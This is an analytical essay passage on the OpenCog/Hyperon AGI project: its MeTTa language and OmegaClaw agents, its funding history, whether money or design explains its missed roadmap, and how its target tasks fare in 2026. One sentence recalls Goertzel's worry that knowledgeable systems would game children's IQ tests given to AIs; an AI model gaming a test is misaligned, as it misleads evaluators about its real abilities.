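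The biggest addition was a programming language, MeTTa. If the AtomSpace contains the statements "Tom is a cat" and "Sophia is a robot", a MeTTa program can search for the pattern "*x* is a robot", find Sophia, and use the name in a new statement. MeTTa programs are also stored as Atoms, so other programs can examine and rewrite them. Potapov argued that if the reasoning rules were ordinary Python code, the system could run them but not reason about them. Rewritable programs also suit the roadmap's last stage, in which OpenCog was supposed to improve itself.

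In 2023 Hyperon was still mostly a foundation. Goertzel and colleagues called it an "in-progress software system" and its development plan "tentative". PLN, MOSES and ECAN were to be written in the new language. The project's experimental interpreter was also slow. A later alternative, PeTTa, ran at least 500 times faster on average, as its developer reported in a forum discussion (Hammer, in *MeTTa language transpiler*). He explained that the slower interpreter lacked most optimisations.

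The ASI Alliance, which includes Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET, announced Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1 at a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2025. Goertzel said that the AtomSpace and MeTTa were now extremely fast and scalable, but that work on the framework remained. Alpha 1 was a set of tools for building a mind. When Sandra (2025) asked on the project's forum what the release covered, the reply listed versions of the AtomSpace and MeTTa. The quick answer to whether the framework could run on the Alliance's test blockchain was "not yet". OpenCog's downloadable Python package, *hyperon*, reached version 0.2.10 in February 2026, but Hyperon was still "pre-alpha" according to the package's description.

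Hyperon's developers have since used it to build software agents. *OmegaClaw Core* describes a system that connects large language models, the technology behind modern chatbots, to a core of about 200 lines of MeTTa. The system runs continuously, manages its own goals and keeps a record of its reasoning. People can talk to one such agent, Oma, on the messaging service Telegram. Goertzel claims in *DeAI After Mythos* that OmegaClaw improves on the security, reasoning and memory of OpenClaw, a similar agent system. OmegaClaw can hold a conversation in simple English, the first item on the 2011 roadmap, but it relies on the language model for much of that ability.

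*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) later proposed a version of OpenPsi for agents that talk instead of moving about. The agent tries to keep each of its needs, which include competence, less uncertainty and a good relationship with the user, within an acceptable range. If a user raises a distressing subject, several needs become urgent and the agent might choose to sympathise before asking a question. Mikeda and Goertzel wrote that these agents "are not themselves" human-level AGI, but would be a manageable setting for developing its motivation.

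In summer 2026, Goertzel described OmegaClaw as "not yet an AGI" and proposed using groups of its agents to help build one. The agents would add one mechanism at a time, such as a new reasoning method, then test the result and keep only what helped. He and his colleagues were already trying preliminary versions of this process. But he said it was only a hypothesis that each improvement would speed up the next, and acknowledged that the mechanisms might not work well together.

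This is more testable than his 2012 approach, which put off any meaningful test until the system was nearly complete. He still expects some abilities to appear only when many parts are combined, but now thinks each useful part should produce a measurable gain somewhere. For three mechanisms, he proposes comparing all eight combinations, from none to all three. If two mechanisms together improve performance by more than the sum of their separate gains, that is evidence of synergy. In 2026, long after the 2012 deadline for joining PLN and MOSES, Goertzel's team was still designing the tasks for such a comparison.

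## Does lack of money explain the shortfall?

In 2020 an interviewer asked Goertzel about the roadmap. He said that OpenCog had never had sizable funding for work on AGI, and that with a budget like that of OpenAI or Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, it would probably have come close to its predictions or exceeded them.

OpenCog was short of money, but it is hard to tell whether more money would have produced human-level AI, because that depends on whether the design was right.

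### Grants for games and robots

Much of the publicly traceable money came from a Hong Kong government scheme for joint projects by universities and companies. Goertzel told The Beachcomber, in *After Epstein* (2026), that $25,000 of private money would bring in nine times as much. Hanson Robotics contributed two small humanoids to the 2013-14 toy-robot project, according to LittleSis' *Funder humanoid robots Hong Kong Innovation And Technology Fund*. Jeffrey Epstein committed at least $113,000, which helped Goertzel secure at least HK$8.9 million in government grants, the South China Morning Post's Mycroft reported in *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong*.

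The Hong Kong grants came to at least HK$8.9 million, or about $1.14 million. Private funding, a tenth of the total, brings that to $1.27 million. The toddler proposal budgeted $3 million for about 60 person-years, or $50,000 each. At that rate, the Hong Kong projects could have paid for about 25 person-years, roughly two-fifths of what Goertzel and Yu thought they needed for an artificial child of three or four. The number may be higher because the grant total is a minimum. But the grants were for game characters and toy robots, so some of the effort went into things a general mind did not need.

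Hanson Robotics was another major supporter, according to LittleSis. The company needed robots that could perform in public, and Goertzel managed a team of scientists and programmers there. His CV also lists him as chief scientist of Aidyia, a Hong Kong investment firm, from 2011 to 2015, so he had another demanding job throughout the roadmap's first five years. At a well-funded laboratory, he could have worked on AGI full time.

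Donations were the obvious way to raise money without tying it to a product. OpenCog's supporters tried crowdfunding in 2013 and a donation drive in 2016, which failed. In *Project PrimeAGI*, the slides from around the time of that drive, Goertzel's team sought $6 million for about 20 technical staff over three years. That is again 60 person-years, at twice the cost of the toddler proposal. The team also listed the money others had attracted: $10 million for the start-up GoodAI, $40 million for another called Vicarious, $500 million for DeepMind when Google bought it, and $1 billion in commitments to OpenAI.

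OpenCog therefore had little money compared with its rivals and with its own estimates of what it needed. Goertzel had asked for $80 million in 2013. His later estimate of $25 million is close to the $20-24 million that the cheaper version of that plan would have cost over eight years.

In an undated set of answers on his website, Goertzel guessed that human-level AGI would arrive between 2020 and 2035 without a massive infusion of money, or in three to five years with one. By that forecast, OpenCog was not yet late in 2021. But the developers had already allowed for being short-handed when they chose the roadmap's dates, so the lack of a rich funder cannot by itself explain why they missed them.

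### The $36 million token sale

In December 2017 SingularityNET, which Goertzel had founded that year, sold $36 million of digital tokens in about a minute. Demand had reached $361 million, according to FinSMEs' *SingularityNET Raises $36 Million in 60 Seconds to Build Next Generation AI* (2017). In *SingularityNET's Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, Goertzel wrote, "I have finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions".

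The sale raised twelve times the toddler project's budget and nearly half of the $80 million. Goertzel replies that SingularityNET had a different focus, which is reasonable because the company had promised its buyers a marketplace for AI services. The money also came late. An eight-year project that began in January 2018 would have ended in December 2025, well after the roadmap's date for human-level AI. Still, Goertzel led the company and had described the money as backing for AGI, so it is awkward for him to leave it out of his explanation of the shortfall entirely.

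In 2026 Goertzel told The Beachcomber that the total for all his AI projects over 17 years was "many tens of millions of dollars, maybe up to $50 million". The upper figure comes to about $2.9 million a year, roughly what he had wanted for the cheap version of the 2013 plan, but it covers commercial projects as well as OpenCog. If it also includes the token sale, all other funders together gave at most $14 million, or less than $1 million a year. Either way, OpenCog's budget was always far smaller than DeepMind's.

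SingularityNET later paid for work on Hyperon. Goertzel told IT Brief UK that one round of grants offered $1.25 million across 14 areas of research, which is more than all the Hong Kong government money that Mycroft traced. One researcher received $80,000 to work on neural networks that incorporate symbolic reasoning. By then, though, the developers were spending on a new software foundation, and they had to postpone many of the roadmap's goals until it was ready.

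### Was the design at fault?

The roadmap's developers had warned that a "profoundly incorrect or incomplete" design could delay them substantially. The table compares what we would expect to see if that happened with what we would expect if OpenCog mainly lacked money.

| Where to look | If money was the problem | If the design was the problem | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work the team expected to finish with the funds it had | Mostly finished, perhaps a little late | Much of it missing | OpenCog apparently missed version 1.0 |
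| Small experiments that combine PLN, MOSES and ECAN | Clear gains, even on toy tasks | Little or no gain | No known results |
| Progress after 2017 | Old milestones follow once money arrives | Developers have to redesign first | A redesign, but OpenCog's share of the money is unclear |
| CogPrime with DeepMind's budget from 2011 | Human-level AI by about 2021 | No human-level AI | Nobody can check |

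The missing version 1.0 is the strongest evidence that lack of money was not the only cause of the shortfall. The developers had not made it depend on the 2011 fundraising drive, and the Hong Kong team's visa problems do not explain why there was still no finished engine years later. But missing that release does not show that the theory of mind behind OpenCog was wrong, since software projects with good designs often run late.

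No known experiment has yet measured cognitive synergy, the central hypothesis. A small one would have cost little. In the virtual-parrot task, for example, a few programmers could have timed MOSES alone, then with PLN, then with ECAN, then with both. Goertzel argued in 2012 that a meaningful test needed nearly the whole system. If he was right, the shortage of staff would be a much better excuse for not running one. But the two-year plan had a small team getting PLN and MOSES to learn from each other by December 2012. Goertzel's 2026 proposal to test mechanisms separately and in combination also suggests that useful tests don't require a complete system.

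Anyone who gave Goertzel $80 million would have been betting that synergy works, a hypothesis his team had not tested at small scale. The missing experiment is not evidence for or against synergy.

OpenCog's problems with speed and usability are easier to blame on a lack of money, because good engineers can fix a slow database. In *Project PrimeAGI*, though, the team called the software "our unfair platform advantage", said it was designed to scale, and criticised academic projects for neglecting scalability and code quality. Within about five years, several developers had decided to start again because of those same faults. The team had misjudged its own software. If the 2016 drive had succeeded, 20 people would have spent three years building on a platform that soon needed replacing, though they might have found its faults sooner.

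Linas Vepstas, the AtomSpace developer, argued in 2019 that AGI research needs money, comparing it to astronomy. Anyone can look at the sky through binoculars, he said, but important discoveries take equipment like the Hubble telescope. But Hubble's builders knew from smaller telescopes that a larger mirror gathers more light, whereas OpenCog's developers had no such evidence that a larger OpenCog would be more intelligent.

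Goertzel's list of what AGI needs has also changed. *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, his 2026 appeal for partners in a new organisation, includes language models "or something similar" that learn while acting in the world. It also includes OmegaClaw, which depends on a language model, and FabricPC, software for neural networks that learn by a different method from the standard one. He writes that his team built none of this in response to the recent loss of faith in scaling. That is fair for the AtomSpace, PLN and ECAN, which are much older. But in 2011 OpenCog assigned perception to DeSTIN, and its language software relied heavily on explicit grammar and logic. If the new parts are necessary, the old design was incomplete in the way the roadmap's caveat described.

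A commenter on the post doubted that an AI needs a built-in reasoning engine. The commenter's example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which writes out its reasoning as code or text, runs the result and corrects it. The commenter thought people work in much the same way. If the commenter is right, a general intelligence can work around the problem that PLN solves.

### The same tasks in late 2026

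Other groups have since spent far more than OpenCog ever had, mostly on large neural networks. Goertzel argued in 2020 that scaling up narrow methods would not produce AGI. The roadmap's specialist tasks are a useful test of that claim, because he and his colleagues chose them as steps toward AGI.

Theorem-proving has advanced furthest, though the roadmap promised only first experiments in it by 2016. Goertzel predicted at the start of 2026 that AI would contribute that year to long-standing open problems, possibly including the Clay Millennium Prize problems (*Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*, Electronic Specifier). It did so in October, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

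AI has come nearly as far in programming. The roadmap scheduled OpenCog to learn to program in 2019-21 so that it could improve parts of itself. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, but it was less good at deciding what to write. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group, gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to match a recent training method they had not seen. The better one achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the method.

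Robots are further from the roadmap's household helper. In an earlier conversation on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Currents 072*), Rutt described a test credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in a random American kitchen. He thought no machine could even start it. Goertzel agreed, and added that a robot vacuum cleaner could not cope with his living room. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a humanoid that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, but a production line is far more predictable than a stranger's kitchen. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid that same month, the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Goertzel forecast that robots in 2026 would be able to fetch things and open doors, but he did not forecast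 robot butlers.

The artificial scientist was supposed to run a small laboratory alone. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues report that 637 researchers in the US and UK thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while 25% had a shrinking one. This suggests AI has sped up thinking and writing more than experiments, which it would also have to handle for a laboratory to run without people.

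Many current products would satisfy the roadmap's vague description of a personal assistant. Goertzel complains in the OpenBGI post that developers get models to remember earlier sessions by adding software around them, without improving the models themselves. An assistant that learned from experience would be closer to what Goertzel wanted in 2011, though users may not care where the memory is if it works.

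In the early 2010s, Goertzel worked out a way to give children's IQ tests to AIs and robots, but found no funding for it. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, he says that current language models and robot-control models would pass, though he does not consider them AGI. He adds that he was already worried at the time about knowledgeable systems gaming the test. A high score was the main goal of the robot project he proposed in February 2013, so even complete success might not have shown what he hoped.

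This supports part of what Goertzel said in 2020. Large budgets did produce machines that can do much of what the roadmap described, mostly some years after its dates. But those machines used a different design, and their builders had evidence that the networks improved with more data and computing power. Nobody has comparable evidence for PLN, where the combinatorial explosion may use up any added computing power. With DeepMind's money, OpenCog might have produced much more software without making its system much more intelligent.

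Goertzel still thinks that scaling current language models "likely won't" deliver AGI, as he wrote for Electronic Specifier. He accepts that predicting the next word could in theory lead to superhuman intelligence with unlimited resources, but with realistic resources he expects language models to be a component of an AGI and not its main architecture. In the OpenBGI post, he claims that ten times the training compute now improves benchmark results only about twofold, and that reasoning over long tasks is improving slowly.

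The claim about long tasks looks wrong. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates how long skilled people would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. For its mostly software tasks, the figure was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours for public models on a newer, harder set, and METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Goertzel's broader point may still hold, since developers have also changed how they train models and given them tools and other software. But if every such change counts as something other than scaling, it is hard to say what result would prove him wrong.

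### His later dates

In 2015 Goertzel expected a convincing demonstration by 2020, and in 2020 he expected one by 2025. In a 2024 interview with Koetsier, *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, he said human-level AGI itself was three to eight years away, which means between 2027 and 2032.

His 2026 forecasts are for AGI built by anyone, including rivals such as LeCun, so they could come true even if OpenCog's design contributed nothing. In the OpenBGI post, he wrote that human-level AGI could arrive in as little as 12 to 18 months but could "easily" take 36 to 48. In Electronic Specifier, his best guess was 2027-28.
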